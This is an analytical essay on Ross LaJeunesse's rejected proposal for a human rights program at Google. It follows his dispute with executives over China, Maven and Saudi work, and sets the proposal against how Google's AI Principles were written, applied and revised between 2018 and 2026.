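# Ross LaJeunesse's Proposal for a Human Rights Program at Google and Its Relation to the AI Principles

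## LaJeunesse's work at Google and the background to the proposal

Ross LaJeunesse was Google's global head of international relations until April 2019. From June 2017 he pressed the company to adopt a company-wide human rights program, which would have included a public commitment to established standards and the staff and procedures to test new products and markets against them. Senior executives never agreed to it. He left in a reorganization that he considers retaliation and that Google says was unrelated to anyone's performance. He made the story public in January 2020, while running as a Democrat for the US Senate in Maine.

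In June 2018, a year after LaJeunesse's first request, Google published its AI Principles, a set of rules for developing and using artificial intelligence. When The Washington Post asked Google about LaJeunesse's complaint, the company said those rules guided its decisions. The episode is therefore relevant to a wider debate about whether human-rights commitments make a company more accountable than ethics principles it writes itself. Accountability here means that someone other than the decision-maker can check a decision against a known standard and impose a consequence.

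Most of what outsiders know about the proposal comes from LaJeunesse, who was running for office when he gave his account. The fullest version is in the Post's story, which the NZ Herald reprinted. The Post's reporters also saw emails and documents from the time. Other Google employees, and in part Google itself, have also described the projects that alarmed him.

### Censored search in China, 2006 to 2010

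LaJeunesse joined Google in 2008, according to Engadget's *Former Google exec says he was pushed out for defending human rights* (2020). Google had already been censoring its Chinese search results for two years.

From 2000, Google offered Chinese-language search from servers outside China, and Chinese internet providers filtered the traffic. Schrage (2006), a Google vice president, told a US House committee in *Testimony of Google Inc* that, as a result, Google.com was unreachable in China about 10% of the time and its pages took more than seven times as long to load as those of Baidu, the main local competitor. Baidu's share of the search market had grown from 2.5% in 2003 to 46% in 2005. Only servers inside China would fix the problem, and those required a license that obliged Google to remove links to material illegal under Chinese law. Google accepted the terms and launched Google.cn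 in January 2006.

Schrage estimated that the filtering would affect fewer than 2% of Chinese searches, and argued that a fast, slightly censored service would give people more information than a slow one that the providers filtered anyway. As safeguards, Google would tell users when it had removed results, host Gmail and its blogging service outside China, and leave the unfiltered Google.com running. It had also consulted human rights groups and reviewed each service before offering it in China, a process close to what specialists now call a human rights impact assessment. But Google applied no outside standard, and decided for itself how to balance three of its own commitments: to satisfy users, to expand access to information and to respond to local conditions.

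The arrangement lasted four years. In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack from China on its systems, in which intruders stole intellectual property. Google wrote in *A new approach to China* (2010), published on January 12, that the attackers mainly wanted to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They seem to have accessed only two accounts, without seeing the contents of any messages. Separately, Google found that third parties had routinely read the email of dozens of advocates for human rights in China, probably after stealing their passwords through phishing or malware. Citing the attacks and a year of tightening censorship, the company said it would stop filtering Google.cn, even if that meant closing the site.

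Google sent LaJeunesse to Hong Kong that same month as its first head of policy in Asia. Google said its executives in the United States had made the decision, and his job was to carry it out. For months he traveled to Beijing every week to negotiate with the government. On March 22, Google (2010) announced that it had ended the censorship and was sending mainland users to its uncensored Hong Kong site. Chinese officials then threatened to revoke its license. In June, Google replaced the automatic redirect with a page linking to the Hong Kong site, as Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010) reported. Google withdrew its search service from mainland China but kept research and sales staff there.

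LaJeunesse later presented 2010 as the year Google put human rights ahead of profit, and blamed a change of leadership for what followed. ITPro's *Former Google exec rails against firm over human rights policies*, summarizing his essay, reports that the idea of censored search in China first came up in 2010 and that the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, rejected it. This account is too favorable to the founders, because Google had already censored search in China for four years while they held executive posts, and stopped after an attack on the company itself.

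### The ventures that alarmed him

LaJeunesse went on to run international relations from Washington, but he remained the person Google turned to on China. He told the Post that within a year of the withdrawal, the Maps team approached him about launching there, and that a new plan for re-entry seemed to come up every year. Much of the pressure to return came from Android, Google's phone operating system, because Google could not run an app store in China or require phone makers to feature its search app without accepting Chinese demands on censorship and user data. For some years, Google relied in good part on LaJeunesse to prevent bad decisions about China, and he intervened when a plan raised concerns, as with Project Sidewinder, a proposed Android app store for the country.

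LaJeunesse did not manage to stop Project Dragonfly, a plan for a censored search app for China that a few executives, including chief executive Sundar Pichai, began discussing in 2016. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) described an app that would block thousands of words and phrases, including "human rights" and "student protest", link each person's searches to a phone number and track the user's location. The system would rely on a Chinese partner's data centers, which the authorities could easily access. According to an earlier report in The Intercept, the partner's staff would have been able to add to the blacklist themselves. Dragonfly dropped a safeguard Google had used in 2006, when it kept personal data out of China. LaJeunesse says he warned that the Chinese government would expect access to user data, and that the project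 moved forward in 2017 anyway.

Executives also bypassed Yonatan Zunger, a veteran engineer who was reviewing Dragonfly for privacy. Google required its legal, privacy and security teams to review every new product, but Zunger told The Intercept that Scott Beaumont, Google's head in China, wanted the review to be a formality. Zunger said that when Beaumont heard what the reviewers planned to examine, he answered, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." The reviewers still wrote their report, which concluded that in China Google would find it difficult or impossible to contest government requests, or even to tell people how it might use their data. In late June 2017, senior leaders held the meeting where Zunger had planned to present these findings, but nobody told him or the security team that it was happening. Three other people who worked on Dragonfly supported Zunger's account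 of Beaumont's conduct. Google declined to answer questions.

LaJeunesse modeled his program on Google's handling of privacy and security, so Dragonfly complicates his case. Executives avoided a compulsory review with staff and a written report, and the internal rules had little force until outsiders learned of the project. The privacy team then did more than anyone else inside Google to stop it. The Intercept revealed Dragonfly in August 2018, and also that its engineers were using search queries from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned. The privacy team had not known about the queries. According to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018), the team confronted the managers responsible, the engineers lost access to the data, and work largely stalled.

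More than 1,400 employees signed a letter complaining about the secrecy. Pichai defended the plan by saying that Google could answer well over 99% of queries without censoring anything, an argument similar to Schrage's in 2006. Jack Poulson, a research scientist who resigned over Dragonfly, replied in The Intercept that human rights and basic political speech are not "an ignorable edge case." He was right, because a censor who cares about a few subjects needs to block only a few searches. In July 2019 a Google vice president, Karan Bhatia, told a Senate hearing that the company had abandoned the project. *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2019) includes a transcript of the exchange. Google did not rule out a later return to search in China.

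The second Chinese venture was much milder. Li's *Opening the Google AI China Center* (2017) announced a small team in Beijing that would do basic AI research and support Chinese academics, on the view that AI "has no borders." LaJeunesse objected that in China no real line separates government, industry and universities, so research done with one could serve the others. MacroPolo's *Google China 2.0 and the Ethics of AI Engagement* (2018) raised a similar worry about technologies that would save lives and also strengthen a surveillance state. These concerns are not evidence that the center's work harmed anyone, and Google disbanded the center after two years. The decision to open it seems to have stung LaJeunesse because it came as a complete surprise to him. He took it as proof that he could no longer influence what the company launched.

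Google's cloud division signed a contract in September 2017 for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (Fortune, 2018) reported that more than 4,000 employees signed a letter against the contract and at least a dozen resigned. On June 1, 2018, the head of the division told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Employees had no rule to appeal to and succeeded by protesting, but their success has not lasted. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes a new agreement that lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." Close to 600 employees signed a letter against that deal when news of it leaked, but management did not back down.

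The cloud division was also seeking business from the Saudi government. LaJeunesse wrote that its executives wanted to hire their own policy team, which would have kept his team from reviewing their contracts. He also accused Google of hosting Saudi government applications, including Absher, which lets men track and control the movements of female relatives. The Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, quotes his complaint that these executives "had little patience" for debating principles before taking on a paying client. This part of his account has the least support because it rests on his word about internal conversations. Google was interested in the Saudi market, though, and in December 2020 it announced a cloud deal with Aramco, the state-controlled oil company.

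### The human-rights standards, and what Google had already accepted

LaJeunesse wanted Google to commit publicly to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the statement of basic rights that the United Nations adopted in 1948. It covers the rights to life, privacy, free expression, freedom of movement and equal treatment. It was written with governments in mind and gives little guidance on what a company should do.

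The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, from 2011, set three expectations for every company. It should adopt a policy commitment to respect human rights. It should carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for its effects on people's rights. Where it has caused or contributed to harm, it should provide a remedy or help to provide one. The Guiding Principles are not legally binding.

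Due diligence can include a human rights impact assessment, which is a study of how a single product, launch or market entry may affect people's rights. Silicon Republic reported that LaJeunesse wanted one for every product launch and every new market. Google says it already conducts such assessments across its products.

The Aramco deal shows why the difference between a single study and the full due diligence process matters. By 2021 Google had publicly committed to both UN documents. Human Rights Watch (2021) and other groups asked what it had done to examine the risks of storing data in Saudi Arabia, a country with a record of spying on dissidents. Google answered that an independent assessment had taken place and that it had dealt with the problems identified. It did not say how, and outsiders could not judge the quality of the assessment. Under the Guiding Principles, due diligence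 should include meaningful consultation with the people at risk, and companies should explain how they are addressing the harms.

Google had accepted some outside checking well before LaJeunesse made his proposal. It was a founding member of the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, nonprofits, academics and investors that periodically assesses how its member companies protect free expression and privacy. Critics also help govern it. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *China hackers hit media companies and activists online* (2010) quotes a press-freedom advocate who represented his organization on the board. LaJeunesse considered Google's membership one of the things it could be proud of.

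The Initiative still left large gaps. Dragonfly involved free expression and privacy, the two rights the Initiative covers, yet Google developed it in secret while a member. Periodic assessments review what a company has already done, so they are poorly suited to catching a project that most of the company has never heard of. Maven raised questions about killing and Absher about women's freedom to travel, neither of which fits easily under those two rights.

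LaJeunesse's own reason was more practical. He told the Post that he could not count on Google to include him or his deputies in decisions, or on anyone to heed them if it did. The company was expanding fast into countries with weak rule of law, its founders had grown distant, and newer executives were in charge. He first made the request in June 2017 to Kent Walker, Google's chief lawyer and head of policy, who was also his mentor. That month, Google's leaders discussed Dragonfly without the engineer who had reviewed it. Google signed the Maven contract and announced the Beijing center only after the request, so those two ventures on his list cannot have prompted it, but they strengthened the case he was already making.

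## What the proposed program contained and how Google's leadership answered it

LaJeunesse's original plan was ambitious, and he began cutting it back almost as soon as he had described it to Walker. Under the full plan, Google would commit publicly to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, give product and engineering teams a place to take doubtful designs for internal review, make human rights impact assessments mandatory, and have a dedicated team coordinate the work. Gizmodo Australia lists the first three parts from LaJeunesse's January 2020 essay. *A top Google exec pushed the company to commit to human rights* (Tiku, 2020), in the Washington Post, describes the fourth as a team of employees in functions such as supply chain, policy, and ethics and compliance, who would coordinate Google's assessments of human rights risk and help prioritize them.

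The reach of the reviews is not entirely clear. Kan (2020), in *Former Google Exec*, wrote that every element of a product's design would have gone through one. Gizmodo Australia quotes narrower wording from the essay, which describes a mechanism for teams "to seek internal review." That suggests teams would have requested a review when they had doubts and could have avoided one if they wanted no questions. The assessments would have been harder to avoid. Ingram, in *Human rights expert says Google pushed him out after China criticism*, reported that they would have covered all major product launches and market entries. Someone would have had to decide what counted as major, but a return to search in China would have qualified under any definition.

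LaJeunesse modeled his program on the privacy system Google adopted during his time in Asia. Google had overhauled its practices after a scandal over WiFi data collected by Street View, the Google Maps feature that shows photographs of streets. It trained employees in privacy principles and gave a director of privacy a more senior position. Both steps would carry over to human rights easily enough, since training helps engineers notice a problem and a senior specialist gives them someone to take it to.

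Google had rebuilt its privacy work under pressure after a public embarrassment. LaJeunesse was asking it to do the same for human rights without that pressure, before any such embarrassment. He tried to present the timing as an advantage. He told Walker that companies like Yahoo had set up programs only after a human rights disaster, whereas Google could lead and take credit for things it already did, such as its part in founding the Global Network Initiative.

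### Why he wanted the commitment to be public

LaJeunesse cared most about the public commitment, and he wanted it largely for use inside the company. He gave the example of a policy employee who learns that executives are planning an app like Dragonfly. If the employee could only say that it was a bad idea, the executives could weigh that opinion against the size of the Chinese market. A commitment would let the employee answer that Google had made a public promise and, as LaJeunesse put it, was "really going to be raked over the coals" if it broke that promise. He also expected the commitment to get his team into discussions it might otherwise miss, including the decision on Dragonfly itself.

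This works only if someone who objects knows about the project and the executives expect outsiders to hear of it eventually. LaJeunesse met the first condition, since he says he had heard about Dragonfly before it had a code name. The second is less certain, because executives worked to keep the project secret, and breaking a promise does them little harm while nobody outside knows. But Dragonfly did leak, and it embarrassed Google badly even without a formal promise. A formal promise would probably have made the embarrassment worse.

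A commitment to the Universal Declaration would not have settled the question on its own either. Pichai could still have cited his 99% figure and argued that the app served people's right to information. To rebut him, someone would have needed to study how the blocking and tracking would affect the people searching, which is the purpose of an impact assessment. The commitment and the assessments therefore depended on each other, which makes LaJeunesse's next step look like a mistake.

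### Two years of objections

LaJeunesse had reason to expect a sympathetic hearing from Walker, his mentor. During the negotiations with Beijing in 2010, LaJeunesse had a heated phone call with Walker and another senior lawyer about the safety of Google's staff in China. Walker called back that evening to tell him he was doing the right thing, which LaJeunesse remembers as one of the most compassionate acts he experienced at Google.

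According to the Post's story, as reprinted in the NZ Herald, LaJeunesse decided in June 2017 to ask for a "narrative" about human rights instead of the full program because he did not like the look on Walker's face. He still wanted Google to publicize its commitment to established legal standards. LaJeunesse wrote in his essay that executives turned him down each time he recommended a "Human Rights Program," which suggests that he kept asking for more than a narrative. The press accounts do not make clear which version the executives were considering each time.

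The first written answer came the same month, when Walker replied to an official memo from LaJeunesse. In an email to several executives, Walker wrote that it would be better for product teams to deal with human rights. Taking each issue on its merits would feel "more grounded and authentic," he wrote, and would "fit better with Sundar's product focus." The Post quoted the email, making this the best-documented exchange in the affair.

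Walker's position was reasonable. The people who build a product know it best, and a problem in Maps may have little in common with a problem in cloud hosting. If the memo was by then asking mainly for a narrative, Walker also had a point that dealing with actual problems is better than publishing a statement about them. LaJeunesse replied that Google had not trained its product teams for the job. The forum thread *I Was Google's Head of International Relations. Here's Why I Left* quotes this passage of the essay at length. Product teams also want to launch their products, so they are not neutral judges of whether they should. And some of the decisions that worried LaJeunesse, such as whether Google belonged in China, concerned the whole company, so no team could make them by examining the merits of its own app.

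When LaJeunesse argued his case again, he met a different objection. The Daily Beast's *Former Google Exec* reports that his boss told him a company-wide commitment might increase Google's legal liability. The Post, citing LaJeunesse, says Walker raised this objection. LaJeunesse says he then supplied the opinion of outside experts, who "re-confirmed" that the fear was unfounded. The press accounts do not name the experts or quote their opinion, so it is unclear whether they addressed the risk Walker had in mind.

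LaJeunesse had dropped the plan's internal measures but refused to give up the public commitment, the part to which the liability concern applied most directly. He valued the commitment because people could hold Google to it, and a company's chief lawyer could be expected to dislike it for the same reason.

At this point, by his account, a colleague suddenly took over the policy team's discussions of Dragonfly. LaJeunesse saw this as a way of sidelining him, and it shut him out of the very discussions he had wanted the commitment to get him into. He concluded that the executives were determined to go ahead. The Verge's *Former Google human rights chief says he was 'sidelined'* quotes him as saying, "They don't want to hear what I had to say." Google maintained that Dragonfly was only ever an experiment. The timing suggests he was sidelined, but managers also take a contentious project away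 from someone whose mind is made up, and LaJeunesse had been arguing against new launches in China since 2011.

In 2018, employees protested against Dragonfly and Maven, putting pressure on Google that had been missing a year earlier. LaJeunesse tried to reframe his proposal in terms that senior people might accept. When Google held meetings about forming an AI ethics council, he sent his deputies, hoping the company would be more open to the advice if it did not come from him.

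Google was meanwhile developing its own answer, the AI Principles, which it later cited to the Post in its defense. They included a pledge not to design or deploy AI whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights." That is close to the language LaJeunesse wanted, but it applied only to AI. His worries included a search app and the hosting of Saudi government data, and a company can do a lot of harm with either without using AI.

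The pettiest objection was about which of Google's corporate blogs should carry the human rights statement. LaJeunesse saw this as another excuse. It could also mean that he had made more progress than he thought, since people do not usually argue about where to post something they have already decided not to post. It is hard to know without a date or the emails.

By LaJeunesse's account, Walker never vetoed the idea but kept raising new reservations and questions for two years, an experience LaJeunesse compared to quicksand. His essay makes the stronger claim that executives found "an excuse to say no" every time. Both accounts can be true if each "no" rejected a particular request without ruling out the program. Walker may have been unpersuaded and too polite to say so. But a flat refusal with reasons would have given LaJeunesse a decision to contest or take to Pichai. Without one, he had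 nothing to appeal, and his opponents could easily leave the question open.

Google gave a reason for not adopting the proposal after LaJeunesse had left and gone public. Silicon UK's *Former Executive Slams Google Over Human Rights* reports that the company told the BBC it already conducted human rights assessments for its services, and that it did not think the more centralized approach he recommended was best, given how much its products differ. Walker had written nearly the same thing in June 2017, so the company's view on the main question seems to have been steadier than LaJeunesse's description of one excuse after another suggests.

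Google also told the Post that it had no equivalent of the human rights directors whom Facebook and Twitter had hired, and that it relied on cooperation between teams. Google's *Respecting rights*, a company blog post, describes how this works for free expression and privacy. Employees across the company do the daily work and can take problems to senior management, a global human rights policy lead supports them, and the board gets quarterly updates. LaJeunesse's proposal would have added to this system a central team with authority over launches and a standard that outsiders could cite against the company. Google later accepted at least part of this and set up a central Human Rights Program.

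### The reorganization

In February 2019 Google told LaJeunesse that it was eliminating his role. It was reorganizing its policy staff into regional and product-specific teams, and said his job did not fit the new structure. Until then he had led 23 people, whose work ranged from election safety in Latin America to disputes with Russia and China over the future of the internet. The reorganization also shifted the focus of two members of his team who worked on human rights.

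LaJeunesse and Google describe what came next differently. According to his essay, as quoted by Silicon UK, Google first said that it had no job for him, although the policy team had about 90 vacancies. After he hired a lawyer, the company said there had been a misunderstanding and offered him "a small role in exchange for my acquiescence and silence." Google said it offered him "a new position at the exact same level and compensation," and that he declined. The title was foreign policy institutions leader, which LaJeunesse thought sounded like a glorified lobbying job. In an interview that Maine Public carried, he called it a "meaningless position" meant to put him, a gay man, "back in the closet."

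LaJeunesse and Google may both be describing the same job accurately, since a company can preserve someone's grade and salary while taking away his staff and influence. The sharper disagreement is over whether the offer required him to stay silent. LaJeunesse says it did, and Google's published statement does not address the point. He left without signing a nondisclosure agreement.

Most accounts date his departure to April 2019, but the Washington Times (2020) gives May. Maine Public's report that he left three months after the news in February also implies May. More importantly, Google did not fire him. Business Insider's *Former Google exec says he was 'sidelined'* notes that he left voluntarily after the company eliminated his role, so "pushed out" is his interpretation of events.

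LaJeunesse's case for retaliation starts with his record. He had 11 years of glowing reviews, a 98% approval rating as a manager in the latest one, and a place since 2012 in a selective program for Google's top talent. But Google never criticized his performance. It said that the reorganization affected many members of the policy team, and told the Press Herald that its commitment to human rights was "unrelated to and unaffected by" the changes. The 90 vacancies he cites are better evidence, if he has the number right, because Google could presumably have given him one of those jobs before he hired a lawyer if it had wanted to keep him.

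Even if Google did retaliate, it may not have been over the human rights program. LaJeunesse had also complained to human resources about a diversity exercise in which employees sorted themselves by identity and he had stereotypes shouted at him. Afterward, he says, a senior human resources director told a colleague to "do some digging" on him in an email and accidentally copied him. Soon after, he learned he was losing his job. If he describes the email accurately, it is at least as much evidence of retaliation for his workplace complaints as for his two years of memos to Walker. Google told the BBC that it "rigorously" investigates claims of inappropriate conduct. None of the press accounts cites a document showing why the company eliminated his role.

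### How far to trust his account

In a social media post that Boing Boing (2020) reproduced, Tiku said the Post's story was based on interviews with LaJeunesse, emails and documents. In the story, Tiku quoted Walker's June 2017 email and cited LaJeunesse, emails and documents for the statement that Walker "bristled" at the idea. The story relies mostly on LaJeunesse's account for the other exchanges with Walker, including the worry about liability and the long series of later reservations.

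It is therefore well established that LaJeunesse made a proposal in June 2017 and that Google's head of policy preferred to leave human rights to the product teams. Google has never denied that he made the proposal, and its reply to the BBC more or less confirmed the preference. The company disputes his account of the job offer and the reason for the reorganization, but it has not given its own version of the two years in between. Walker declined to comment.

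Other witnesses have added little. William Fitzgerald, who worked for LaJeunesse in Hong Kong, told the Post that Google's leaders had depended on LaJeunesse through two and a half years of their most fraught relationship. That supports LaJeunesse's standing in the company but concerns an earlier period. The deputies he sent to the ethics council meetings could presumably confirm or correct much of his story, but the press accounts do not quote them.

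The Senate campaign gave LaJeunesse an obvious reason to tell the story well. He had entered the race in November 2019, one of four Democrats seeking to unseat the Republican Susan Collins, and Kan noted that the essay might bring him publicity. Seven weeks after the essay appeared, he was promoting a ten-point plan for technology policy. Axios' *A former Google executive is vying for Susan Collins' Senate seat* (2020) described this as an attempt to use his industry knowledge to win the seat. Google alluded to the race when it wished him "all the best with his political ambitions." His views had also changed since he worked at Google. On a panel in 2012, he credited private companies and users, not governments, with the internet's success, but as a candidate he said technology companies could not regulate themselves.

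None of this weakens the June 2017 email as evidence, because Walker wrote it more than two years before the campaign began. LaJeunesse also turned down a job at the same pay and kept his freedom to talk, which lends his account some credibility, although he moved back to Maine within two weeks of leaving and may already have had other plans. The campaign gives more reason to discount what he says about Google's motives. He wrote that Google "had never intended to incorporate human rights principles" into its business decisions. An email in which Walker proposes a different way of handling human rights cannot establish that, and the claim is hard to reconcile with LaJeunesse's own pride in what the company did in 2010.

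## What the AI Principles promised and how they were applied

Google published its AI Principles on June 7, 2018, six days after telling staff that it would let the Maven contract lapse. The protests explain the timing, but Google had probably begun drafting earlier. According to the Google staff profile *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, Gennai co-wrote the Principles with a group of experts in 2017. If that date is right, Google was preparing company-wide rules for AI in the same year that Walker told LaJeunesse it would be better for product teams to deal with human rights.

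### The 2018 text

Google's *AI Principles* opens with seven objectives. AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that fit the other objectives. Google worded several of these as things it would seek, strive or aspire to do. It was firmer about four kinds of application that it would not "design or deploy":

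- technology that causes or is likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone injure them
- technology that gathers or uses information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technology "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights"

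The ban on overall harm is weak, since Google would still go ahead with a risky product if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The human-rights ban has no such exception, but how much it rules out depends on the meaning of "purpose."

Google's ban on weapons covers a technology's "purpose or implementation", but its human-rights ban covers only "purpose". This may be careless drafting, but it makes the human-rights ban easier to satisfy. For example, a cloud service with AI tools stores data and runs software for paying customers, which doesn't contravene human rights principles. If a security ministry uses the service to sort through dissidents' messages, the ministry is violating human rights, but the product's purpose has not changed.

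Search raises the same problem. A search engine's purpose is to help people find information, and Pichai defended Dragonfly in roughly those terms. He could also have cited the first objective, in which Google said it would make information available while respecting the "cultural, social, and legal norms" of the countries where it operates, since China's legal norms include censorship.

Under the seventh objective, Google's reviewers would consider more than a technology's purpose. They would also consider its likely use, how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful use, and whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom system. A reviewer could have used these factors to object to an AI contract with the Saudi government. But reviewers only had to weigh the factors, and supplying a general-purpose tool presumably counted as the lightest form of involvement.

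"Widely accepted" is also vague, because Google did not name a treaty or declaration. Nearly every government accepts free expression as a principle, and China's constitution guarantees it. An executive could endorse the principle and still argue that blocking a few thousand phrases was a legitimate restriction.

Google ran into a similar difficulty with its surveillance ban. In its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update*, Google acknowledged that "norms" can mean different things to different people. Its human rights staff and Business for Social Responsibility, an outside organization, helped it settle on minimum tests of legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality, which come from human rights law. Four years after publishing the principles, Google was interpreting them with the kind of outside standard LaJeunesse had wanted from the start.

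### The first criticisms

Human rights specialists saw most of these problems within weeks. In *Google*, its analysis of the new text, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 welcomed the effort but found the language vague. Google had not defined AI, so the scope of the rules was uncertain. It promised to avoid unfair "bias" rather than "discrimination," which would have had a legal meaning. It did not explain how it would weigh harm to one group of users against benefit to another. ARTICLE 19 also pointed out that companies often collect data for ordinary reasons and the police demand it later, which a ban on surveillance technology could easily miss. The group wanted Google to cite specific international standards and apply them in every country.

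McGregor and Ng (2018), in *Google's new principles on AI need to be better*, an article for The Conversation, focused on effects. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company is responsible for how its actions affect human rights as well as for their purpose, so a harmless purpose does not excuse harmful effects. They also objected to weighing benefits against risks, arguing that a company may not help some people at the expense of other people's rights. That is a little too strong, because human rights law lets governments restrict some rights, including privacy and expression, when necessary and proportionate. But a court can review a government's judgment, whereas Google's test was whether it believed the benefits were greater.

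Their most practical complaint was that Google had not said how it would remedy harm or how the people affected could bring a claim. Google had promised "appropriate" human direction and control of its AI without explaining who would decide what was appropriate. The 2025 revision and then the Pentagon agreement used the same word.

### Who applied the Principles

Google said in 2018 that the launch process for every new project, product or significant feature would include "a check for fit against topline principles." ARTICLE 19 could not tell which principles those were and found no description of how the reviews would work.

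In December, Google added that a Responsible Innovation team, founded by Gennai, made the initial assessments. The team included human rights specialists alongside ethicists, social scientists and lawyers. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on particular cases. A council of senior executives decided the hardest cases, including those that affected several products. 9to5Google noted that the company did not publicly name the members or leaders of these groups.

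This system affected some of what Google released. In its first six months, the reviewers completed more than 100 reviews, and Google held back a general-purpose facial recognition service that it could have sold. In another case, Google published a research paper on synthetic speech but withheld the code because people might use it to imitate someone's voice. For AI, the system gave engineers a place to take doubtful designs, as LaJeunesse had wanted.

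The reviewers had more trouble with products whose uses they could not foresee. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) describes Cloud AI Hub, an online library where organizations could share ready-made AI models. Outsiders would publish much of the content, and Google conceded that it would be difficult to check all of it against the Principles. The company launched the library after writing special terms of service, promising to remove problematic content, and planning ways for users to identify trustworthy models. These precautions were sensible but left much of the checking to users.

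Google's one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, explained that any team could ask for advice and that reviewers also examined a pipeline of upcoming work. The reviewers decided whether Google should pursue an application, and their decision could become a precedent. Google described no way for anyone outside the company to request a review or appeal one. The objective of being accountable to people included feedback and appeal as features of the AI systems themselves, so a person could perhaps contest a system's decision about them, but not Google's decision to build the system.

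The public learned how many reviews took place and read about a few cases that Google had selected. The three cases in the 2019 report concerned synthetic speech, Cloud AI Hub and gender bias in Google Translate, and none involved a sale to a government.

In 2022, Google expanded the Responsible Innovation team and moved it into its Office of Compliance and Integrity. That office worked across every product area, so the move should have given the team more reach. In 2023, the number of reviews more than doubled to over 500, mostly for generative AI. According to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), the company was also spreading the work across functions and merging it into its general system for managing business risk.

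The Responsible Innovation team is hard to trace after that. In *Building for our AI future*, an April 2024 note to staff about working "better and faster," Pichai wrote that Google was moving some responsible-AI teams to Google DeepMind and had recently moved others into Trust and Safety. He did not name Responsible Innovation. The head of Trust and Safety signed the introduction to Google's next report on responsible AI (Google, 2024), so the team's work most likely ended up there. Google (2025) listed safety, privacy and security as the focus of its checks before and after launch. It did not list human rights, though they may still come up in those reviews.

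### The outside council

Google also tried to get outside advice. On March 26, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight people who would discuss the company's hardest questions under the Principles. This was probably the ethics council whose planning meetings LaJeunesse's deputies had attended. The members included a privacy economist, a philosopher, a former diplomat, the head of a drone startup and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, but no one from a human rights organization.

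Google abolished the council on April 4, before it had met. TechRadar's *Google forms advisory council to keep AI on the straight and narrow* attributes the closure to criticism of controversial appointments. Walker's post includes a note that the council could not function as Google wanted "in the current environment" and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions.

Bryson, a member of the council, thought the world had lost something useful. She wrote in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that the council was going to spend its entire first meeting testing a draft policy on facial recognition, and that Google had deliberately chosen people who would criticize it bluntly. The council might well have improved that policy. But Walker gave the members no power to block a product and no role in hearing complaints, which was a weaker role than the Global Network Initiative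 already gave outsiders. They would have met four times in 2019, after which Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions.

### The 2025 revision

The 2018 text ended with a warning that the list of banned applications "may evolve." Google removed the list on February 4, 2025, but kept a reference to human rights, which three Democratic senators quoted in a letter to Pichai (Office of Senator Markey, 2025).

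| | June 2018 | February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What Google undertakes | Not to "design or deploy" certain technology | To ensure "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" |
| Where human rights come in | Google rules out technology whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | The oversight and other measures should "align with" the same principles, and also with "user goals" and "social responsibility" |
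| Weapons and surveillance | Specific bans on both | No specific ban |

The new wording is better in two ways. It no longer depends on a technology's purpose, so it can cover harmful effects, as McGregor and Ng had wanted. It also includes due diligence, as the UN Guiding Principles do. But Google no longer gives human rights as a reason to refuse to build a technology. It also puts human rights next to users' goals, without saying which should prevail when the user is a government that wants to track its critics.

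The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference "almost meaningless" and the old commitment "clear and bold." In 2018, ARTICLE 19 had doubted that the old commitment had any concrete meaning. Both have a point. The old ban was vague about borderline cases, but an employee could cite it against a project plainly meant for repression. Under the new wording, it is hard to imagine an employee stopping a project by arguing that Google's feedback mechanisms were not appropriate.

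Google gave its reasons in a blog post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They described a global competition for leadership in AI, argued that democracies should lead it, and wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that "supports national security." This explains why Google might want military customers, but not why it dropped the ban on technology whose purpose violates human rights, since a democracy that respects those rights should have no need of such technology. The post did not mention the removals. When the news agency AFP asked about them, a spokesperson referred it to the post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

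William Fitzgerald, who had worked for LaJeunesse in Hong Kong and later helped organize the Maven protests, was not surprised. In *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on military artificial intelligence*, Olson reports Fitzgerald's view that Google had been under intense pressure for years to win military contracts. He recalled that the US deputy defense secretary visited the cloud division in 2017, when its staff were already building the infrastructure for top-secret work. Fitzgerald now regards the victory over Maven as "an anomaly in Silicon Valley's trajectory." On that view, the 2018 bans were a concession to employees that Google withdrew once it was able to.

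### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

Google's April 2026 deal with the Pentagon allows any lawful use of Gemini. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes that the full contract is classified, and outsiders know its terms mainly through the technology publication The Information. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the central clause, in which the two sides agree that Gemini is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control," and that it "should not be used" for either.

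Google cannot enforce this. The contract gives it no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making," and requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. By contrast, Google's 2022 guidelines on surveillance had suggested contracts that restrict what a customer can do and regular checks that the customer is using the technology as intended.

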